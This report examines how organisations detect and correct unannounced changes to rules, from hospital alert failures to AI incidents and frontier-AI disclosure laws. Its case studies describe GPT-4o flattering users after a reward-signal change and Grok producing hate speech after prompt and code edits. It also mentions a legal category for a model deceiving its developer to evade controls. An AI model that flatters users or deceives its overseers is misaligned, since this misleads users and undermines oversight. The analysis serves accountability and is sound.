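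The number of reports depends on how many events occur, what share of them someone notices, and what share of those someone reports. If 200 events occur and staff notice half and report 40% of what they notice, the organisation receives 40 reports. A campaign that persuades people to report 80% would double the count even if the number of events stayed the same. The count therefore gives a minimum number of events but not the rate at which they occur, and a rising count may be good news if it means people are noticing or reporting a larger share of events.

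For missed changes, the share that someone notices is the hardest to raise, because a person working from an old rule thinks everything is normal. A missed change is even harder to notice when it has stopped something from happening, which leaves nothing to see.

### The alerts that went quiet

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used software that reminded doctors of tests and treatments their patients needed. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults in it in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016). Two stopped or reduced alerts that should have appeared, and two produced many false ones.

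| Alert | What had changed | How long | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code, elsewhere in the software | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missed | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | The rule itself, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missed | Researchers' graphs, after the alert had resumed |
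| Reminders in general | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed after a server restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost immediately |

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can disturb the thyroid. The software was supposed to suggest a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year without a test in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still checked for 40. The change had no visible effect for a year because patients already on the drug kept the old code and new patients would not have triggered the alert in their first year. After that, the daily number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the new code replaced those with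 the old one.

Wright discovered the fault more than three years later, when he was showing the alert to other researchers and it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day. To estimate how many alerts had been missed, the team fitted a trend to the days when the alert was working, allowing for weekends, and projected it across the faulty period. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts, but the software produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients affected is smaller than that, because one patient can set off the same alert many times.

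The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts. State law required regular lead testing, but the alert for tests in two-year-olds had abruptly begun firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Staff were supposed to log every edit to a rule by hand, but the log had no entries for this rule since 2006. A little-known automatic log appeared to show several edits, but a fault in that log made it impossible to recover their order and dates.

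The researchers eventually had backup tapes restored from a month before the fault and a month after it, and studied the rule in each. Someone had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status without filling in which values should count. The software treated the blanks as false, so the alert could never appear. Someone later removed the conditions, again without an entry in the log. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake, in which case any tests would have been run on the other rule.

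Clinicians' reports worked well for detecting floods of alerts. One page of reminders suggested a mammogram and a cervical smear for a two-month-old boy, which anyone would notice. But no clinician's report led the team to either of the alerts that had stopped firing. Users also often knew about faults that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of, so a complaint did not always reach someone who could check what had changed.

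The team surveyed medical information officers through a professional mailing list to see whether other hospitals had the same problem. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one such fault, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen named software upgrades as a cause, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields. Users' reports had revealed faults at 24 of the hospitals, continuing tests at nine, and reviews of how the alerts were performing at six. None of the respondents was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The survey shows that the Brigham was not the only hospital with such faults, but it is weak evidence of how common they are, because people who had experienced them were probably more willing to reply.

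*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) collected 68 alert faults from 14 American sites. Users had reported 37 of them, through help-desk tickets, safety reports or direct contact with the people who maintain the rules. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. The true share of missing alerts may well be higher, since most of the cases came from people's memories of faults they already knew about. One hospital switched off its flu vaccination reminder after every season, and in two years the person responsible for switching it back on was on leave.

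### Watching the rate of alerts

At another hospital in the collection, a connection to an outside service failed and an alert about medical scans disappeared for four days. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor caught the problem because the alert had dropped from more than 1,000 appearances a day to none.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, used control charts to look for such drops in five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. These charts flag a count that is further from its average than chance would explain. For counts of independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so an alert that averages 100 appearances a month should nearly always stay between 70 and 130 (100 ± 3 × 10). The charts also flag smaller shifts that persist, such as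 eight counts in a row on the same side of the average.

An expert inspected the graphs by eye and picked out 21 suspicious alerts. Four were real faults, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four faults. In one, an alert about a blood thinner depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. The pharmacy replaced that entry with the real drug during routine maintenance and had no reason to think it was changing a safety rule.

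The charts could handle only 154 of the alerts, because the others had never been steady enough. They caught 18 of the 19 alerts in this group that the expert had marked, but they also flagged 44 that he had not. Those figures measure agreement with the expert, so they don't show how many real faults he and the charts both missed. Soumi Ray and colleagues later tried six statistical methods, all more elaborate than the charts, on four hospital alert systems. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* reports that all six found the known faults, which is an easier test than finding new ones.

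A shift in how often staff dismiss an alert can also expose a change outside the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mayo Clinic's review of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff. In April 2023, staff began dismissing one alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions, far more often. Technicians found no error in its logic and no recent edit. But the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time, and interviews with staff suggested that this was one of several factors.

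AI developers could chart the number of requests a safety filter blocks in the same way. If a filter normally blocks 1,000 requests a day and the count drops to 600 one day, someone should find out why, even if no user has complained.

### Reporting a breach inside an AI company

An AI developer's staff are the people most likely to notice when the company's conduct no longer matches its framework. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, to protect them from retaliation, and to provide a route to the board if a report concerned that officer. It also promised to investigate reports and keep the board informed of substantial cases.

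When Anthropic revised its rules in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that its staff had been unclear on how and where to record changes to its provisional evaluations. The revision also lengthened the interval between routine evaluations from three months to six. A test that was three days late under the old rule would have been nearly three months early under the new one, so readers cannot judge a report that says only "late" unless they know which version of the rule applied.

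Employees also need to be free to speak outside the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site *Vox* exposed it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. The "reasonable cause" standard should protect someone who honestly relied on a superseded version of the framework.

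But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an odd edit to a system prompt may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, and the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting them in November 2025.

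### Incident reports to governments

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The triggers are severe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
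- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The act adds a fourth case, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives a limit of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

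The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on the harm. A developer that has signed the safety chapter has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

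Neither scheme expressly requires a developer to state whether a rule, prompt or configuration had recently changed, and nor do the older ones.

| Scheme | Deadline | What the report has to cover | Recent change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Ten days, to keep the waiver | The reporter's own account, with prompts about causes and contributing factors | No separate question |
| Licensee event report | 60 days | Cause, method of discovery, earlier similar events | Only as part of the cause |
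| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether internal use was involved | Not among the items in the act |
| EU Code | Two to 15 days | Chain of events, model involved, response, root cause | Only as part of the cause |

California's office may ask for more than the act lists. It could add one question about when the model, prompt, filters and governing procedure were last changed, which would take the developer a few minutes to answer. The thorough analysis of causes in the European Code should eventually uncover the same facts, but a regulator that receives several first reports in the same week might want to know immediately that they all followed one update.

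All the deadlines in the table run only from discovery, except the Code's limits of two to 15 days and the waiver's ten days, and even those depend on what someone knows. A fault like the one in the amiodarone alert could last three years without a deadline starting to run.

### AI incidents that began with a change

In 2025, developers publicly blamed changes to their systems for at least four incidents. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. In May, xAI attributed Grok's remarks about South Africa to an unauthorised edit of its system prompt. In July, xAI blamed Grok's hate speech on an update to code that fed instructions to the chatbot. The update had been live for 16 hours. In September, Anthropic published an account of three faults in its own systems.

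All four accounts came from the companies' own posts, and the incidents happened before SB 53 took effect. Most probably would not have required a report under it anyway, because they did not involve a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. California's reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The public therefore cannot count how many incidents begin with a change.

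The four cases resemble the hospital's floods of false alerts in that users could see something was wrong. But if a developer accidentally switched off a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, a user who got an answer would have no reason to complain, and one with bad intentions would want to keep quiet.

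## How causes are corrected and the correction checked

Once someone has traced an event to a change, they can undo the change. Engineers at the Boston hospital repaired the amiodarone alert the day after its failure was discovered. To keep staff from changing another drug's code without checking which alerts depend on it, a hospital also has to alter the way they change codes.

Quality managers distinguish a correction from a corrective action. FDA's *MDSAP QMS P0009 Nonconformity and Corrective Action Procedure* takes both definitions from an international standard. A correction eliminates a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement, while a corrective action eliminates the cause so that the failure does not recur. In an audit guide shared with regulators in four other countries, FDA gives the example of a batch of mislabelled medical devices. Relabelling the batch is a correction,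 but companies often stop there because finding out why the labels were wrong is harder.

### What the rules require

Criterion XVI of Appendix B, the American quality rules for nuclear plants, requires an operator to promptly identify and correct every "condition adverse to quality", from a defective part to a departure from procedure (eCFR). If the condition is significant, the operator must also determine its cause, act to prevent it from recurring, and report all of this to management.

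Clause 8.5.2 of ISO 13485 (ISO, 2016) requires medical device manufacturers to review each nonconformity, determine its cause, decide whether action is needed to prevent a recurrence, and take that action without undue delay. They must then verify that the action has not made the device less safe, and review whether it worked. Criterion XVI does not expressly require that last review, although the NRC's inspectors look for one.

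Neither rule requires a full investigation of every slip. The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), which regulators and device makers wrote together, gives the example of a research report that omits a new supplier's number. If this is a single oversight and the report gives the supplier's name, the company can leave the report as it is. If the name is missing too, staff should add both so that others can trace the part. If several reports have the same gap and staff don't know the procedure well, the company should add the missing information and look for the cause.

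In the guidance's last variant, nobody can identify the supplier, so the company can investigate but cannot make a correction. An organisation that has overwritten the old version of a rule is in much the same position, because it has nothing to restore.

### The steps in order

The invented pump procedure, in which an "editorial" edit replaced "every three months" with "periodically", needs seven steps:

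| Step | For the pump |
|---|---|
| Contain the harm | Test the pump today |
| Restore a known version | Reissue "every three months" and reset the maintenance software |
| Find the extent of condition | Search for other procedures that have lost a time limit |
| Find the cause | The proposer chose the label, and nobody else compared the wordings |
| Find the extent of cause | Look for other departments where proposers label their own edits |
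| Remove the cause | Have someone else choose the label |
| Review the effect | Recheck later "editorial" edits for lost requirements |

A problem should be contained even if its cause is not yet known. The Global Harmonization Task Force accepts that a manufacturer may have to stop shipments or warn customers before it knows the cause, and may need different measures afterwards.

Restoring the old version is usually the fastest repair, but it is also a change and can bring back old errors. If the revision that introduced "periodically" also corrected a wrong valve number, reissuing the previous version would restore the wrong number. Someone should therefore compare the old version with the withdrawn one before staff use the restored version.

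NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), a procedure for inspecting plants after a problem of some safety significance, distinguishes extent of condition from extent of cause, which people often confuse. The extent of condition is where else the same fault exists, such as the same failed valve or inadequate procedure. The extent of cause is where else the same root cause could have done harm, perhaps in a different form. In the NRC's example, a plant found that equipment for cooling the reactor in an emergency was wrongly aligned. A search for other misaligned cooling equipment would not have covered the fire protection systems, but the fire protection staff realised that their systems used the same method of tagging and alignment, so they changed their procedure and trained their people.

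Teams can't always settle the extent at the start. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, advises reviewers to reconsider it as they learn about the cause and to avoid a "checklist mentality".

Inspectors can also accept too narrow a search. After an illegal shipment of radioactive waste from a plant in Washington state, the NRC's inspectors accepted the operator's review of the extent of condition as appropriate, and an NRC employee formally dissented. In NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel agreed with the employee on this point. The inspectors' own report had listed poor procedures for cleaning up the fuel pool, inaccurate survey documents and no formal management of used filters. Given these problems, the panel could not understand how anyone had found the review adequate.

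The NRC lists eight common methods for finding a cause. Change analysis, in which the team asks what has changed since the task last went well, is the best suited to silent changes. But a team that takes its list of changes from the changelog will miss a silent one, so the team also has to compare the old and new texts.

A root cause, in the NRC's definition, has to pass four tests:

- the problem would not have occurred without it
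- the problem will not recur once it is gone
- removing it also prevents similar problems
- the operator can realistically remove it

A lightning strike does not pass the last test, but a failure to plan for lightning can. The NRC also warns against several false causes. One merely restates the effect, as in "the test was late because staff missed the date". Another is the violation of a requirement, as in "someone changed the rule without approval". This describes what happened, and the investigator still has to ask why the system allowed it.

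Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues objected in 2017 that the name "root cause analysis" encourages people to look for a single cause. The NRC allows for several causes and expects the operator to explain why it ruled out the alternatives.

The operator must also establish how long the problem existed and who could have caught it earlier. These questions also apply to the NRC's own inspection procedure. According to its revision history, a 2016 revision overstated the objective on finding the extent of a problem, and the agency corrected the wording in August 2021. The history records only the correction, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked why the error had lasted five years.

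### Why fixes fail

The NRC tells inspectors to look closely at solutions that consist only of training or a changed procedure, because these are "sometimes overused". Retraining is quick, cheap and easy to prove with an attendance sheet, but the error can still recur. In the NRC's example, a tagging error left a valve in the wrong position at a plant that had responded to a similar error by training individuals. The plant then has to explain why the training did not work. The Global Harmonization Task Force also warns that a new procedure, with training in it, may not be enough to correct a systemic cause.

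Studies of hospitals support the warning. In a 2017 study, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at an American academic hospital. Of the 499 solutions proposed, training was the most common type (20%), and reinforcing existing policy made up another 15%. Several types of event recurred despite repeated analyses. In 2018, Peter Hibbert and colleagues rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria and classed only 8% as strong. A strong action makes the error difficult or impossible, for example through redesigned equipment, while training counts as weak. Neither study measured what each recommendation achieved, so these ratings reflect how well each kind of action should work in theory.

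Training is the right remedy when people never learned about a properly announced change, but not when the change was unannounced, because people who followed the published rule did nothing that training could improve.

Another common failure is to close the case too early. OpenRegulatory's *List of CAPAs*, a free template for logging corrective and preventive actions, includes a sample entry about a company with no safety officer. The action is to appoint one, and the test of its effectiveness is a year without another failure under the same requirements, but the entry closes after a week. The action is also arguably a correction rather than a corrective action, since filling the post does not explain why it was empty. The entry is only an illustration, but companies that copy the template may copy these mistakes too.

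In 2020, after an audit by its inspector general, the NRC revised its procedure to deal with unfinished fixes. Inspectors now separate the actions a plant has taken from those it has only planned, and record a date for each planned action so they can return. Under its current definitions, the NRC treats an action to prevent repetition as complete only when the plant has fully implemented it and inspectors have confirmed this.

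A completed corrective action may not have worked, and a short period without a recurrence is weak evidence that it did. If a fault occurs at random twice a year on average and the fix does nothing, there is still a 61% chance that the next three months will pass without a recurrence (e^−0.5). That chance falls to 5% only when the period is extended to 18 months (e^−3).

When a fault is this rare, testing the fix directly is better. Someone could submit a deliberately mislabelled edit and see whether the new check stops it, just as an organisation can plant changes to test its reviewers. For more frequent faults, the FDA has auditors compare the dates of corrective actions with later trends in complaints and defects. They look for problems that continued after the action and for new ones that began after it, because a fix can cause new faults.

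### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published two accounts of this within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave one main cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a system outage.

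The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

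For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 6 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 4 points above the frank one. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 2 points, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 2.

The combined model generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery itself. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results. It released the model on the strength of those results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

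OpenAI had missed earlier opportunities too. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec already discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI contained the harm fairly quickly. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which it could do because it had kept a working copy. The restoration took about a day.

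OpenAI's review of the extent of the problem was uneven. It looked beyond flattery and named hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as other behaviour that its release process did not treat as a reason to stop a launch, which amounts to a review of the extent of cause. But GPT-4o had received five major updates in a year, and neither account reports whether the earlier ones had also made the model more flattering. Without that check, users had only OpenAI's assurance that the restored version was "more balanced".

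OpenAI promised six improvements in its second account. Most addressed the release decision, which was sensible because the next bad update might have nothing to do with thumbs-up ratings, but none had a named owner, a deadline or a measure of success. OpenAI planned to add an opt-in test phase only "in some cases", so skipping it would not break the promise. A nuclear operator would have had to show an inspector its corrective measures. The NRC also evaluates how well each plant finds and fixes problems, through a team inspection of 64 to 81 hours every three years.

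There is some public evidence on three of the promises:

| Promise | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | The August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gave a sycophancy score of 0.052 for its main model and 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better) | Kept for that release |
| Let poor behaviour block a launch | Outsiders seldom see the launches that a company decides against | Hard to check |
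| Announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not" | One clear announcement in August 2025 and one incomplete one in September | Partly kept |

In August 2025, OpenAI did almost exactly what it had promised in May: it announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", described the changes as subtle, and reported that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy.

The September case is less clear. Early that month, OpenAI wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model. In late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. OpenAI did not explain the change until users complained, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote on X that the company had begun testing the new routing. OpenAI had announced the plan but not the day it took effect, so users could not connect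 the odd answers with the change. The difference between routing messages to another model and updating a model hardly matters to someone whose answers have changed, though the company could argue that routing is not an update.

The promise also covers only ChatGPT. It does not protect a business whose software reaches OpenAI's models through the API.

### Grok fails again

xAI's correction in May 2025 was also quick. Within hours of the unauthorised edit that set Grok talking about "white genocide", the company had restored the previous prompt. But this was already a repeat event. In February, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls, Grok had briefly suppressed certain sources. These were sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed that edit on an employee who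 had previously worked at OpenAI.

Blaming an employee identifies who made the edit but doesn't explain why one person could make it. If xAI had checked two months after the February edit, it would probably have found no recurrence and might have concluded that the matter was closed.

xAI's May statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, announced three remedies. But as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out, it did not say how the edit had been possible or why it had at first gone unnoticed. xAI's explanation, an "unauthorised modification", describes the violation of a requirement, which the NRC warns against treating as a cause.

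xAI blamed Grok's hate speech on a code update of 7 July, which brought back old instructions that the company had stopped using, including the line about matching the tone of a thread. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X on the afternoon of 8 July.

| Remedy announced in May | Bearing on the July failure |
|---|---|
| Extra checks so that employees cannot change the prompt without review | Little, because the instructions came in through a code update |
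| Publishing the prompts on GitHub | Little, because readers could see the prompts but not the code that selected them |
| A team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours | Relevant, but the instructions still stayed live for 16 hours |

The first two remedies addressed employees editing the prompt without permission, so if xAI's explanation is right, they did not cover the second cause. The broader weakness was that instructions could reach the model without anyone checking the full set it received. In an extent-of-cause review in May, xAI could have looked for other ways this might happen, and a search for old instructions still stored in the system might have found the ones that returned in July.

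xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Two days before Grok's posts caused an outcry, the company had added a line to its published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. It soon deleted the line. If that line contributed, GitHub did help, because outsiders could find it and ask about it. The review of prompt changes would then have failed in a different way, by letting the line through.

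After the July failure, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt. These measures address the instructions that caused the failure. A stronger safeguard would be to compare the complete instructions with the approved text just before the model receives them. A program could hash everything except the users' posts and stop if the result did not match the hash of the approved text. This would catch an employee's unapproved edit or a faulty code update, but not a bad line that a reviewer had approved.

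### A worked record

Suppose an AI developer's procedure for testing dangerous capabilities requires "ten attempts at each question", and a question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. On 2 March, someone changes the requirement to "up to ten attempts" and records the change in the changelog as "minor wording". On 20 April, an engineer notices that a test report lists only three attempts.

The edit matters a great deal. If a model succeeds on a question one time in ten, ten attempts will reveal this 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but three attempts only 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A model could now pass a test that it would have failed in February. The company opens this record:

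| Step | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Suspend release decisions that rely on tests run since 2 March | Head of safety testing | 20 April |
| Restore | Reissue "ten attempts", show testers both wordings and withdraw scripts that use a lower number | Document controller | 22 April |
| Extent of condition | Repeat every test that used fewer than ten attempts; recheck the past year's "minor" edits | Head of safety testing | 8 May |
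| Cause | Find out why nobody questioned the label | Quality manager | 15 May |
| Extent of cause | Find other teams whose authors label their own edits | Quality manager | 22 May |
| Corrective action | Have someone outside the author's team label each edit with both wordings in view; block publication without that person's approval | Head of engineering | 12 June |
| Effectiveness review | Recheck the next 20 "minor" edits; pass if none changes a requirement | Internal auditor | 11 December |

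Suppose the recheck in May finds that 6 of the past year's 40 "minor" edits (15%) changed a requirement. If the new process made no difference, 20 edits in a row would avoid this mistake only about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰), so 20 correct edits would be good evidence of improvement. If the company closed the record after two correct edits, a useless fix would pass 72% of the time. The record should therefore stay open past December if staff have made fewer than 20 minor edits by then.

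The test can also fail a fix that mostly works. If a fix cut the rate of mislabelling to 2%, a sample of 20 edits would still contain at least one mislabelled edit about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). After a single failure, the auditor should therefore examine the edit and extend the sample before anyone abandons the new process.

The company also owes an explanation to anyone who relied on the tests. The changelog entry for the restored version could read: "From 2 March to 22 April, this procedure allowed fewer than ten attempts. It now requires ten again. We are repeating the affected tests."

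## What the law requires and what outside monitors add

Recent laws on advanced AI require developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks, but not to the internal procedures behind them. A developer that changed a test from "ten attempts" to "up to ten" would not have to announce the change unless the framework itself gave the number. Even a developer that revises its framework can probably meet its legal duties without telling readers which commitments changed.

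### What a developer must publish

California's SB 53 places its main duties on large developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the act as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The section does not require the developer to list the changes or keep the old text online. It also lets the developer publish after the change has taken effect, so staff could work under a new rule for up to 30 days while the public still reads the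 old one.

A developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The same penalty applies if a developer breaks its own framework, which gives it a reason to loosen a rule before breaking it. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A changelog that called a major loosening "minor wording" might violate this, but leaving the change out is harder to describe as a statement.

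Under the EU's rules, the regulator learns more about changes than the public does. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must include a changelog with every update to their safety framework, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". They must give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, within five business days of final internal approval. But they need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code does not expressly require the summary to include the changelog.

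Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act follows California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says a large developer must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

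Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The act takes effect in 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A state senate amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly used California's wording on material modifications. A software vendor's handout, Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), gives the same 30-day limit.

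| Rule | Framework duties start | What the developer owes after a revision | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | New text and a justification | 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| EU Code (voluntary) | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | New text and a changelog of how and why | Five business days after approval | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
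| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New text and a justification | 30 days | The public |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | New text | 30 days | The public |

The state laws may not last. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the non-profit Midas Project, Gallagher reports that the White House recommended in March 2026 that federal law override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

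### Why, how and what

A justification explains why a developer revised its framework, and a changelog describes how. An enumeration lists each material change and its direction.

A changelog entry can explain how and why a rule changed without stating the old and new rules. The full entry in Microsoft's changelog reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". It gives the how (an adjusted cadence) and the why (regulation), so it arguably does what the Code asks. An enumeration would instead state that the minimum frequency of framework reviews went from every six months to every twelve, and label the change as weaker.

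Zhu argues that the law should require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would also satisfy this requirement.

One of Zhu's reasons is that auditors check a company's conduct against its written promises, so an auditor who has only the current framework will treat every unannounced weakening as part of the standard. This will matter more once Illinois requires audits. The other reason is that voluntary disclosure has been unreliable. Even Anthropic, the only developer to publish redlines, did not publish one for its largest revision.

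Zhu also looked for signs that SB 53 had already helped. On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before the act took effect, and 67% in five completed afterwards. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and Anthropic's rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell. The comparison can't show what effect the law had, but it gives no reason to think that requiring a justification has solved the problem.

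xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 is a simpler test. If SB 53 covers xAI, as seems very likely, and dropping the numerical limit on lying was a material modification, a justification was due by 30 July, but Zhu found no account of the revision. xAI could argue that the new framework explains itself, or that the modification was not material to the framework as a whole. The act doesn't define the term, so a court might have to decide.

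### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic goes beyond California's requirements in one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued on 19 December 2025. In it, the company promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The July 2026 version has an itemised changelog, but for most changes it still doesn't indicate whether the rules became stricter or looser.

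| Date | Part of the changelog entry, in brief | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | Revised the risk tiers in all four categories to fit new threat models and assessments | Whether each tier became easier or harder to reach |
| 8 June 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to track the threat better | Whether the threshold rose or fell |
| 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research to match Anthropic's main policy | The same, without consulting the main policy |

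A reader could normally work out the direction by comparing versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three. The same problem affects the "minor terminology" changes it lists for June and July. A law that required developers to list their changes would therefore also need to require them to keep earlier versions available.

Gallagher objects on more basic grounds that Anthropic created this document to comply with SB 53 and made it much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. On her account, the law can enforce this vague document but not the more detailed policy.

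If she is right, the duty to justify material modifications may not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could then legally revise its best-known commitments without saying why, although in practice it has published long explanations. This also weakens Zhu's comparison of revisions before and after SB 53, because version 3.0 of the policy accounts for 86 of the 239 later changes. Leaving that version out hardly affects the result, since the rate for the other four revisions is also 67% (102 of 153).

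### Objections to a required list

Listing every change seems manageable. At ten minutes each, the 86 changes in version 3.0 would take about 14 hours to list. Legal review could make that several times longer, but SB 53's framework duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and most revisions are smaller than version 3.0. Software can produce a redline in seconds, which removes most of the work.

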